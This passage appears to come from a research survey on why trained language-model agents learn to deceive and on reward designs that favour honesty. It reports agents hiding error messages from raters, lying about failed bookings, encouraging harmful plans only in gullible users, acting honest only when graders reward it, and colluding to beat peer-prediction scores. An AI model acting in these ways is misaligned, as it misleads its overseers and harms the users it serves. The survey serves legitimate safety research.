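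The gains in win rate are harder to interpret. Before revision, the two bidders' reported win rates in single bids add up to no more than 16%, even though the client was instructed to name a winner. The paper does not explain this. A rise from 12% to 56% may therefore be partly due to whatever kept the early rates so low.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to improve without lying and warned them that getting caught would ruin their reputation, although nothing in the experiment could catch them. About 40% of these agents' turns still contained false claims, and Gemini and Kimi made more separate false claims per session than agents without this guidance. Gemini won every contract in a smaller test with the guidance, but this does not show that honesty can compete, because the agents were not honest.

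Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the fixed judge's choice of winner 96% of the time, so its judgment was not unusually poor. It is a reasonable stand-in for a client who chooses between sales pitches, but not for one who receives the work and then decides whether to hire again.

### Language models in games of hidden roles

Werewolf, Avalon and similar games give some players a secret role and a reason to lie about it, so they are well suited to studying self-play with language models. The closest experiment, reported in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), trained only one side. The researchers first trained a model to control one player while fixed models controlled the others, with a reward of 1 if the player's side won and 0 otherwise.

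The model learned surprisingly little from this reward. In Werewolf, its average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, and in Spyfall it stayed fairly flat. A single result at the end of a long conversation gives little indication of which statements helped, so even a lie that raised the reward may not be reinforced.

Training worked better when it rewarded models for identifying the other players' hidden roles. One small model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. This matters for the argument about adapting partners because it shows a model can learn to see through other players when it gets direct feedback. A buyer rewarded only for the result of each purchase might learn much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues later trained all the players on one side together, but they measured wins,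 correct inferences and influence over votes, not how often the models lied.

Other studies measure deception without training the models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) reports that language models deceive better than people in Mafia, another name for Werewolf, which suggests that models could already have considerable skill at deception when training starts. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models play a four-player conquest game with private, non-binding deals. The models sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations, judging by their private reasoning.

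Instructing O'Neill and colleagues' agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Telling them to bargain harder, or to seek more support from opponents, helped only slightly less, with each instruction raising the rate to 30.9%. This is a fairer test than the bidding experiment because opponents could react to a betrayal later in the same game, though they didn't carry any lessons into the next game.

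None of these studies trained language models on both sides of a conflict of interest and then counted their lies. The laptop example suggests that such a count should include all false statements, not just the ones that fool the buyer, because the seller can keep lying about every faulty laptop even when no lie works. Researchers should also test the trained seller on buyers who believe it, since the buyer it trained with can no longer be fooled.

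## Approval from evaluators who see only part of the work

A model's partner in training is often a judge of its work, rather than a buyer or an opponent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

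The rater is a receiver whose action is to give the reward. Unlike the laptop buyer, the rater has no money at stake and only wants to reward good work. But the rater may see only the assistant's final report, after the assistant has run dozens of commands and read many web pages. If bad work can look better than good work, the assistant's interests diverge from the rater's, even though nobody intended this.

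*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does when the rater sees only part of the work. In its model, the rater sees evidence such as a log and forms a belief *B* about what happened. The *apparent value* of the work is its average value under that belief. If the rater thinks the work is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, its apparent value is 5, whatever it is really worth.

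Raters in the model usually prefer the work with the higher apparent value. If the two apparent values differ by *d*, the rater chooses the better-looking work with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*βd*)),

where *β* measures how consistent the rater is. Since each probability corresponds to exactly one difference, unlimited comparisons reveal every apparent value, up to a constant added to all of them. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats these apparent values as the true ones and looks for the policy with the highest average apparent value.

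### Two ways to look better than the best policy

The *overestimation error* of a piece of work is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are both higher.
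- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its average true value are both lower.

Their illustration of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Spending the full hour on last week's work would inform the adviser better but waste the meeting.

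The main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It compares a truly best policy that does not look best to the rater with a best-looking policy that is not truly best. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals the apparent value minus the true value. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so this difference grows. It can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation combined with the higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation combined with the lower true value is overjustification.

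*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. A worse policy can look best only if it increases the evaluator's net error by at least as much as it reduces the true value of the work.

The theorem applies only when the best policy differs from the one that looks best to evaluators. Even then, the result may be overjustification alone, so the theorem doesn't establish that deception is inevitable.

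### The hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent sets up software on a computer. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, earning a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, so a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 because the rater dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones.

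The rater sees only the log. If it mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped or it failed and hid the error. Let *h* be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The apparent value of this log is then

(1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (1 − 6) = 1 − 6*h*.

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever 1 − 6*h* > −4, or *h* < 5/6. A rater who thinks the agent is probably hiding something may still be too trusting to deter it. In general, if raters value a hidden failure *r* lower than a visible one, the threshold is 5/(5 + *r*), so raters who mind concealment more need less suspicion to deter it.

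The table works out the average values in two situations.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value, CUDA succeeds 50% of the time | Apparent value if *h* is 50% | True value, CUDA succeeds 10% of the time | Apparent value if *h* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

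When CUDA succeeds half the time, the agent should try it and log any error, but hiding errors has the highest apparent value. Hiding them is deceptive inflation, and it is also deceptive by Sobel's definition because the agent could have left an error message that revealed the failure.

When CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop without attempting it. The rater is suspicious enough to deter the agent from hiding a failure, but the rater also suspects an agent that simply stopped, since its log looks the same as one with a hidden failure. Because a visible failure shows that the agent hid nothing, training favours an installation attempt that will probably fail, a behaviour called overjustification.

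Changing the evaluator's level of suspicion would not lead training to select stopping, because hiding errors always looks better. Hiding produces the same log as stopping when the installation fails and an impressive one when it succeeds. Training selects hiding when *h* is below 5/6 and the pointless attempt when *h* is above it.

An agent may also hide problems it did not cause. In another example from Lang and colleagues, some tasks start badly by chance, and training can favour an agent that gives up real value to keep the rater from noticing.

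### Telling the training program what the rater sees

If the problem is the assumption that the rater saw everything, an obvious fix is to drop it. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters. They gave the training program each rater's exact beliefs so that it could search for true values that would explain the rater's choices.

In a second task, used alongside the CUDA task, the agent installs the Python programming language and can then add a package called NumPy. The normal NumPy installation logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same in the log as no attempt. A detailed log would prove success, but the rater finds it annoying.

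| Task | Rater's belief | Truly best policy | Standard training chose | Training with the rater's beliefs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds 50% of the time | 50% that silence hides a failure | Try, log errors | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors |
| CUDA, succeeds 10% of the time | 90% that silence hides a failure | Stop | Try, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time | 90% that silence means success | Try, normal log | Stop | Try, normal log |
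| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time | 10% that silence means success | Try, normal log | Try, detailed log | Try, normal log |

In the third row, the agent learns under standard training to skip the installation and take credit for it. The rater overestimates this work by 4.5 on average. The policy also counts as overjustification, even though the agent shows the rater nothing extra. The term therefore covers more than the needless display its name suggests.

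Knowing the rater's beliefs did not help in the first row. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the rater's choices show only the average value the rater places on the two kinds of success. Those choices are consistent with a rater who highly values successes with the messages off, and a program that infers this preference will learn to switch them off. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. The method worked as intended only in the NumPy case.

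This would be much harder with real raters, because nobody knows exactly what they believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, but their proof applies only when no such ambiguity exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which continues this work, notes that training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments has the same flaw, unless something in the learning process happens to steer the model towards the true values.

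### A belief that does not follow the policy

The rater's belief *B* depends on the log but not on the agent's current policy. Suppose the CUDA agent has learned to hide its errors. It now attempts every installation, so whenever CUDA is missing from the log, the agent has hidden a failure, and *h* should be 100%. The rater still puts it at 50%, and so is in the same position as the trusting laptop buyer.

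A rater who noticed the change would value the silent log at −5, worse than the −4 for a visible failure, so the agent would do better to log its errors again. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the average apparent value of every policy equals its true value. Such a rater could score the agent correctly without looking at the work, by calculating how well the policy does on average. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and no other result in their paper relies on them.

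The result also depends on the rater giving a graded score that rises in step with their estimate of the work. If the rater instead approves any work that is at least 50% likely to be good, the model can still gain approval by influencing that estimate, even when the rater knows its policy. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are correct, it can win approval for 60% of its answers, by the same arithmetic as the laptop seller's test.

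A reward model reflects what raters believed when they made their comparisons. Developers can collect new comparisons after each stage of training, but this helps only if raters have since found out what earlier logs did not show. A rater who never discovers a hidden failure has no reason to become more suspicious. Li and colleagues try to solve this by adding a monitor that sees the agent's whole record and learns faster than the agent.

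A rater can't always prevent the problem by scoring strategically, as Vora and Kulkarni's receiver does. In a scenario adapted from an abstract example by Lang and colleagues, an agent can repair a machine, fake the repair or admit that it did nothing. A fake repair always looks like a successful one, while a genuine attempt fails visibly 10% of the time and then looks the same as doing nothing. If the rater gives 1 to a machine that looks repaired and 0 to one that doesn't, faking earns 1 and a genuine attempt earns 0.9 on average. If the rater reverses the scores, doing nothing earns the most. No pair of scores makes the genuine attempt the agent's best choice.

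A rater who sees all of the work can still misjudge it because its consequences come later. *RLHS* (2025) calls this problem human misprediction and distinguishes it from the one Lang and colleagues studied. In Lang and colleagues' model, everything that matters to the user happens during the interaction. *RLHS* argues that training should also account for what users do afterward and how it turns out for them.

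### An experiment with human raters, and its correction

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training had taught models to fool people. The models were small and are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. In training, automatic substitutes for human raters supplied the rewards. For programs, the substitute checked whether the code passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

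People then had only three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training had barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

These figures are now weak evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and "highly prone to reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

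This criticism concerns the evidence, not the incentive to deceive. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the study's experiments, so the others are in doubt but not refuted. Lang and colleagues had cited the study as detailed evidence of deceptive inflation, however, so the evidence from human raters for their theory is now weaker than it seemed in 2024.

### Learning which users to manipulate

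Companies can also train models on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an early small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations that these users had rated especially well or badly.

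One of their four settings closely resembles the hidden-error example. A user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. In training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip. These lies fit the argument from success rewards unusually well, because the model could see the error message when it told them. Users rated the model before a real traveller would have discovered that the booking was missing.

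In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, all of them rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to give it. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The others rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short background, which for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

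Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. It still did so when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

The reward can favor targeting gameable users even when they are rare. Suppose gameable users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, and other users do the opposite. If 2% of users are gameable and the model can't tell who they are, it averages 0.96 by giving everyone sound advice and −0.96 by encouraging everyone. If it can tell them apart, it averages 1 by encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest sound advice. The gain of 0.04 is small, but the reward contains no penalty to offset it.

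Unlike the sceptical laptop buyers, most users in the therapy setting punish bad advice. If the model had to treat everyone alike, this would also protect the gameable users. But a model that can recognise those users can give bad advice only to them.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This advantage disappears if the raters hold the conversations themselves, because their messages can reveal what kind of people they are.

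Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little change even when the model had trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2% of users were gameable, its scores were no different from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but like the lying penalties discussed earlier, it left other ways to mislead, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

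The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how common such manipulation is in products. The users were language models told what to reward, and their backgrounds may have made the gameable ones easier to recognise than real people would be. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' human study to support their results, and that support has since weakened. However, they found similar behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Later experiments by El and Zou and by Wei and colleagues also showed more false claims after training against most of their fixed audiences, though neither team tested for targeting.

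### Behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader

A model that has learned to please evaluators may behave differently depending on what it believes they reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this by instilling opposite beliefs about the grader in two saved versions of a model, one from early in reinforcement learning and one from late. In one condition, the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task while the organisation's leaders demanded honesty. In the other, it believed the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished.

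The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the models could falsify a log, showed the same pattern.

The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty. Further training seems to have made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader valued, rather than simply reducing it. A developer who tested the model only where it expected a grader to reward honesty would see an improvement and miss how it behaved when it expected the opposite. But the comparison covers only two points in training and can't show which rewards caused the change.

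## Designing rewards under which honesty is the best policy

Economists who design auctions and taxes start from the behaviour they want and look for rules that make it worthwhile. They call this *mechanism design*. Garrido-Merchán points out that a developer writing a training reward is solving the same problem. A scheme is *incentive compatible* if nobody gains by misreporting what they know, or in training terms, if "reward hacking does not pay".

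### The revelation principle

According to the *revelation principle*, whatever outcome people reach in equilibrium under any scheme, even by hiding the truth as they do when haggling, a trustworthy mediator could produce the same outcome with everybody reporting truthfully. Several economists discovered the principle independently around the end of the 1970s, and Myerson (2007) states it in this very general form in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*.

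The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof. In any equilibrium of any scheme, a party with private information *t* sends some message *m*(*t*). A mediator could instead ask each party for *t* and send *m*(*t*) on its behalf. A party that falsely reported *t*′ would get the result of sending *m*(*t*′). It could have sent that message under the original scheme and had no reason to, so it has no reason to lie to the mediator either.

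In the double auction described earlier, a seller with a limit of 0.3 asks 0.45. A broker could instead ask the seller for the limit and enter 0.45 on the seller's behalf. A seller who claimed a limit of 0.4 would only be "lying to himself", in Myerson's phrase, because the broker would then enter about 0.52, which the seller could have asked for without the broker.

The outcome, however, is no better. Buyers and sellers who missed a worthwhile trade in the auction still miss it. In the laptop example, the honest version of babbling is a broker who asks the seller about the laptop's condition and then tells the buyer not to buy, whatever the seller answers.

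Rewarding honesty can also mean giving up worthwhile trades. In Myerson's example, an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose a broker arranges every worthwhile trade at the midpoint of the two reported values. A seller with a value of $0 expects $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. The broker can remove this incentive to lie by changing the rules for cases where exactly one side reports being eager to trade (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100). In those cases, the broker cancels one sixth of the trades and gives the eager side the whole reported gain of $20 in the rest. The eager seller then expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, but one worthwhile trade in nine never happens.

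This works only if the broker keeps the reports secret. An eager seller who learned that the buyer was eager too would expect to make $66.67 by lying and $50 by being honest. A developer can guarantee such rules during training, but the customers an agent meets later haven't agreed to them.

### Learners that miss the honest equilibrium

The Academy adds that a scheme with an honest equilibrium may also have worse ones. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so bidding its true value is never worse than any other bid. Yet *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) notes that honest bidding is only one of many equilibria.

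Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated two learning programs in a second-price auction. The item was worth 1 to one program and 0.5 to the other, so honest bids would have given a price of 0.5. The average price was about 0.27. Once the first program reliably bid above 0.5, the second lost with any bid up to 0.5, so it got no feedback that 0.5 was a better bid than 0.2. People who use such programs can gain by exaggerating their values to their own program.

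*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same failure occurs in general in truthful auctions without randomness, if the winner's program learns at least as fast as the loser's. It also proves that a large class of learners reaches honest bidding when honesty is strictly better than every alternative.

Randomness can make honesty strictly better than lying. In a few rounds, the auctioneer could draw a price between 0 and 1 at random and sell to one randomly chosen bidder at that price if its bid is at least that high. In those rounds, a chosen bidder with value *v* who bids *b* earns (*v* − *b*)²/2 less on average than it would by bidding *v*, so even a bidder who never wins the ordinary auction gets feedback that favors honesty. The drawback is that the item sometimes goes to a bidder who values it less than another does.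 A reward under which honesty only ties with lying, as in Myerson's trading scheme, doesn't push a learner toward honesty.

### Scoring a forecast

If the truth comes out later, a developer can reward accuracy directly. Suppose an adviser thinks a laptop is sound with probability *q* and reports *r*. The adviser later loses (1 − *r*)² if the laptop turns out sound and *r*² if it turns out faulty. The average loss it expects is

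*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the adviser does best by reporting exactly *q*. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Many natural scores lack it. For example, if the loss were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, an adviser who was 60% sure would do best by claiming certainty.

A scoring rule works less well when the adviser also has a stake in the decision. Suppose the adviser earns 1 from a sale, the buyer believes every report and buys if the reported chance that the laptop is sound is at least 0.5, and the developer multiplies the squared-error loss by *w*. If the adviser believes the chance is *q*, raising the report from *q* to 0.5 adds *w*(0.5 − *q*)² to its expected loss and gains it 1. A weight of 4 is enough to deter an adviser who knows that the laptop is faulty.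 Deterring one who thinks it has a 40% chance of being sound takes a weight of 100, and no finite weight deters every adviser whose belief is just below 0.5. Lies by advisers this close to 0.5 do little harm, though, since even at a 40% chance the buyer loses only 0.2 on average.

### Audits and fines

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, but a developer can check only some and heavily fine the lies it finds. If an audit exposes a lie with probability *p* and the fine is *F*, the expected fine *pF* acts like the lying cost discussed earlier. When the buyer believes the claim, the expected fine deters lying only if it is at least 1, the value of a sale. With a 20% chance of detection, *F* must be at least 5, and above 5 for honesty to be strictly better.

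If auditors also wrongly condemn a true claim 5% of the time, a fine above 20 would stop the seller from recommending even sound laptops, so the fine must be between 5 and 20. If they condemn true claims as often as false ones, no fine can deter false claims without also deterring true ones.

Rare audits with large fines may not teach a learner to be honest, although in theory they deter lying as well as frequent audits with small fines and save the developer money. With one audit per thousand claims and a fine of 1,000, a program that lies 100 times has about a 90% chance of never being fined, so early training usually rewards the lies.

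Some training methods also discard the size of the fine. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, the researchers normally replaced each reward with its rank among 16 attempts. Suppose one attempt lies about a faulty laptop and the other 15 are honest. The lie ranks first if the auditor misses it and last if the auditor catches it. With a 20% detection rate, it ranks first four times out of five, and training reinforces it whether the fine is 5 or 500.

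### Partners who sometimes spot a lie

A receiver who notices a lie can respond even if nobody imposes a fine. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds this ability to the model of the shop assistant, who wants customers to buy 0.1 more power than they need. The assistant states how much power the customer needs, and if the statement is false, the customer realises it with probability *p*. Even a small *p* can support complete honesty. With a bias of 0.1, the paper's formula requires a *p* of only about 4%.

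The customer believes every claim that seems honest. After catching a lie, the customer buys the most powerful laptop, rated 1, if the claim was below 0.5 and the least powerful otherwise. Suppose the customer needs 0.3. If the assistant is honest, it loses 0.01, the square of its bias. If it claims 0.4 and the customer believes it, the customer buys exactly what the assistant wants. If the customer catches the lie and buys the most powerful laptop, the assistant loses 0.36. With a 5% chance of detection, the assistant loses an average of 0.018 by lying, which is more than it loses by being honest.

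Better detection can make honesty break down. At a detection rate of 99%, an assistant whose customer needs 0.9 would like to sell 1, and can do so by claiming that the customer needs just under 0.2. The customer almost certainly detects the lie and buys 1, so the assistant's expected loss is only about 0.006. Balbuzanov proves that honesty breaks down above a detection rate of about 98% in this example, but returns if detection is certain. Allowing vague claims removes the upper limit on the detection rate.

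Whether honesty is the best policy depends on how the customer would react to catching a lie, which never happens in equilibrium. Many reactions would be too mild to deter lying. Suppose the customer ignores an exposed liar and buys 0.5, the average need. An assistant that claims the need is 0.4 when it is 0.3 then loses 0.01 if caught, no more than it would lose by being honest, and does better if it isn't caught. Lying is therefore the better choice at any detection rate below 100%. Balbuzanov's result also requires a bias of at most 1/4.

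The laptop seller is harder to deter because it has no sale to lose when its laptop is faulty. If a buyer who catches the lie does no more than refuse to buy, lying earns 1 − *p* from a believing buyer and honesty earns nothing. Even a Bayesian buyer doesn't make the seller honest. Suppose the seller says "sound" every time and the buyer catches 4/7 of the lies. The other 3/7 of the faulty laptops get through, so an unexposed claim has exactly a one-half chance of being true. The buyer's lie detector then has the same effect as the seller's preferred test in the section on persuasion. The seller makes 60% of its possible sales and the buyer gains nothing.

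### Evidence that a seller can withhold but not forge

Checkable evidence can produce honesty without a fine or a lie detector. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how in separate 1981 papers. Suppose each laptop for sale is equally likely to be worth $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500, and every seller has a certificate of the true value. Sellers can show the certificate for free or stay silent. Buyers pay what they expect the laptop to be worth.

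If nobody showed a certificate, every laptop would sell for $300, so sellers of the $400 and $500 laptops would show theirs. The remaining laptops would then be worth $200 on average, so the seller of the $300 laptop would show its certificate too. That would lower the price of the rest to $150, and the seller of the $200 laptop would do the same. Only the worst laptop would be left, so buyers correctly assume that a laptop is the worst one if its seller doesn't show a certificate. Economists call this *unravelling*. Balbuzanov cites a proof by Seidmann and Winter that full disclosure is the only equilibrium in a wide class of such games, including the shop assistant's, so checkable evidence also removes babbling.

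Unravelling stops when some sellers have an innocent reason to stay silent. If half of all sellers have no certificate, whatever their laptop is worth, a silent seller gets about $257. Sellers with certificates for $100 or $200 then stay silent too, because buyers can't tell them from sellers who have no certificate. Unravelling also stops if buyers don't infer from silence that a laptop is worth less. An agent trained with a frozen partner that pays $300 after silence learns to hide every certificate for less than that, without making any false statements.

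### Promising to ignore some answers

A receiver can also commit in advance to accepting only some answers, as Vora and Kulkarni proposed. The receiver then faces what they call the "receiver's dilemma", because accepting more answers gives the sender more ways to lie, but accepting too few discards honest information.

They prove that as sequences of facts get longer, the number of sequences the receiver can recover exactly usually grows exponentially. That number can still be a small fraction of all possible sequences. In the earlier example with four possible needs, accepting two answers per customer recovers 1,024 of the more than one million possible sequences for ten customers.

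Vora and Kulkarni mention a related idea from Jackson and Sonnenschein, which is to link many separate decisions. For the laptops, the buyer could set a quota, promising to buy exactly 30 out of every 100 and letting the seller name which. Calling a faulty laptop sound then uses up a recommendation that could have gone to another laptop, so lying earns the seller nothing. If the seller names the sound ones first, about two of the 30 are faulty on average, because some batches have fewer than 30 sound laptops.

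Under a quota, honesty does only as well as lying, so even a tiny penalty on false claims would make honesty the better policy. Without the quota, a penalty this small did not reduce the seller's lies. The reward would have to cover the whole batch, because a program scored on each laptop separately would still gain from every lie.

### Giving the agent a share of its partner's result

A developer could instead change what the agent wants, by adding the partner's result to the reward with a weight of *λ*. For the shop assistant, this means minimising

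(*y* − *θ* − *b*)² + *λ*(*y* − *θ*)².

The best purchase for this assistant is *θ* + *b*/(1 + *λ*), so the bias shrinks from *b* to *b*/(1 + *λ*). The table shows the results for a bias of 0.1 in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, along with what a laptop seller would earn by selling a faulty laptop.

| Weight on the partner's result | Assistant's bias | Messages possible | Customer's average loss | Seller's reward for selling a faulty laptop |
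|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 3 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 7 | 0.003 | −8 |

The assistant gradually becomes more honest but never completely honest. The laptop seller facing a believing buyer keeps lying until the weight on the buyer's payoff reaches 1, and honesty is strictly better only above 1. Equal weights seem the natural choice, but they leave the seller indifferent because selling a faulty laptop moves 1 from the buyer to the seller without changing the total. Rewarding an agent for the joint result therefore doesn't discourage it from cheating its partner unless the partner loses more than the agent gains.

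The reward also has to use the partner's actual result, because a customer's rating right after the sale has the gaps described in the previous section.

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* mechanism charges each party for the harm its presence does to everyone else. In Garrido-Merchán's example, one bidder values item A at 6, a second values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9. The auctioneer maximises total reported value, so the first two bidders win. Without the first bidder, the others could have got 9, but they now get 5, so the first bidder pays 4. With this charge, each party's payoff rises and falls with the total value, so truthful reporting is its best policy whatever the others report.

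The main drawback, according to the Academy, is that the payments generally don't add up to the cost of whatever the group is buying. This matters little in training, because a developer can hand out as many reward points as it likes. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem from the section on negotiation rules out an efficient, voluntary trading scheme that needs no outside subsidy, but in training the developer can supply the subsidy in reward points. However, an agent trained this way would be learning to report its limit honestly under rules that its real counterparts don't follow.

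### Comparing answers when nobody knows the truth

Scoring rules and audits both need somebody to find out the truth eventually. *Peer prediction* replaces the truth with another informed party's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant scores

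log(probability after) − log(probability before).

Suppose two inspectors independently examine a laptop, each is right 90% of the time, and 30% of laptops are sound. The probability that one inspector says "sound" is 34%. It rises to 74% if the other says "sound" and falls to 14% if the other says "faulty". Using natural logarithms, an inspector who finds a fault and expects the other to be honest scores 0.11 on average by reporting it and −0.68 by saying "sound". An inspector who always says "sound" gives the expert no information and scores zero once the expert knows this.

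Qiu and colleagues show that if all participants start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. A second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs and instead assumes a large and varied pool of participants and experts. Under those conditions, a participant can gain at most a little by lying.

For the training experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the model then answered questions from a set of about 37,000, with one copy instructed to deceive. Training on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. This worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. In a separate evaluation test, ordinary judges did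 worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

These are good results for such a weak supervisor, but the setup was favourable. Only one of the four participants was told to lie, so a false answer usually conflicted with honest ones. The theorems cover participants who lie without coordinating, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely as an open problem.

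Inspectors could score higher by colluding than by being honest. Suppose half of all laptops are silver, and both inspectors call every silver laptop "sound" and every other one "faulty". An expert who knows this can predict one answer perfectly from the other, so each inspector scores 0.69 on average, compared with 0.18 for honesty. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes each report depends only on that participant's own answer. Copies of one language model share many such irrelevant cues and many of the same mistakes.

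*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different score, based on a table of how often two agents give each combination of answers. For the two inspectors, the entries are 0.25 for both saying "sound", 0.57 for both saying "faulty", and 0.09 for each kind of disagreement. The score depends on the square of the table's determinant:

(0.25 × 0.57 − 0.09 × 0.09)² ≈ 0.018.

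An inspector who always says "sound" scores zero. The paper proves that honesty is the best strategy whatever the other agents do, although consistently relabelling the truth scores just as well. An inspector who calls every sound laptop "faulty" and every faulty one "sound" would mislead buyers who take the words at face value, but would score the same as an honest inspector. The swap only changes the determinant's sign, which squaring removes.

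A peer score also has to outweigh any other reward the agent gets from lying. If a buyer believes an inspector's report and acts on it, and the inspector gets a reward of 1 for each sale, a developer using Qiu and colleagues' score would have to multiply it by about 1.3 before the inspector earned more by reporting a fault than by hiding it. Their training experiment had no such competing reward, because the deceptive copy was instructed to lie.
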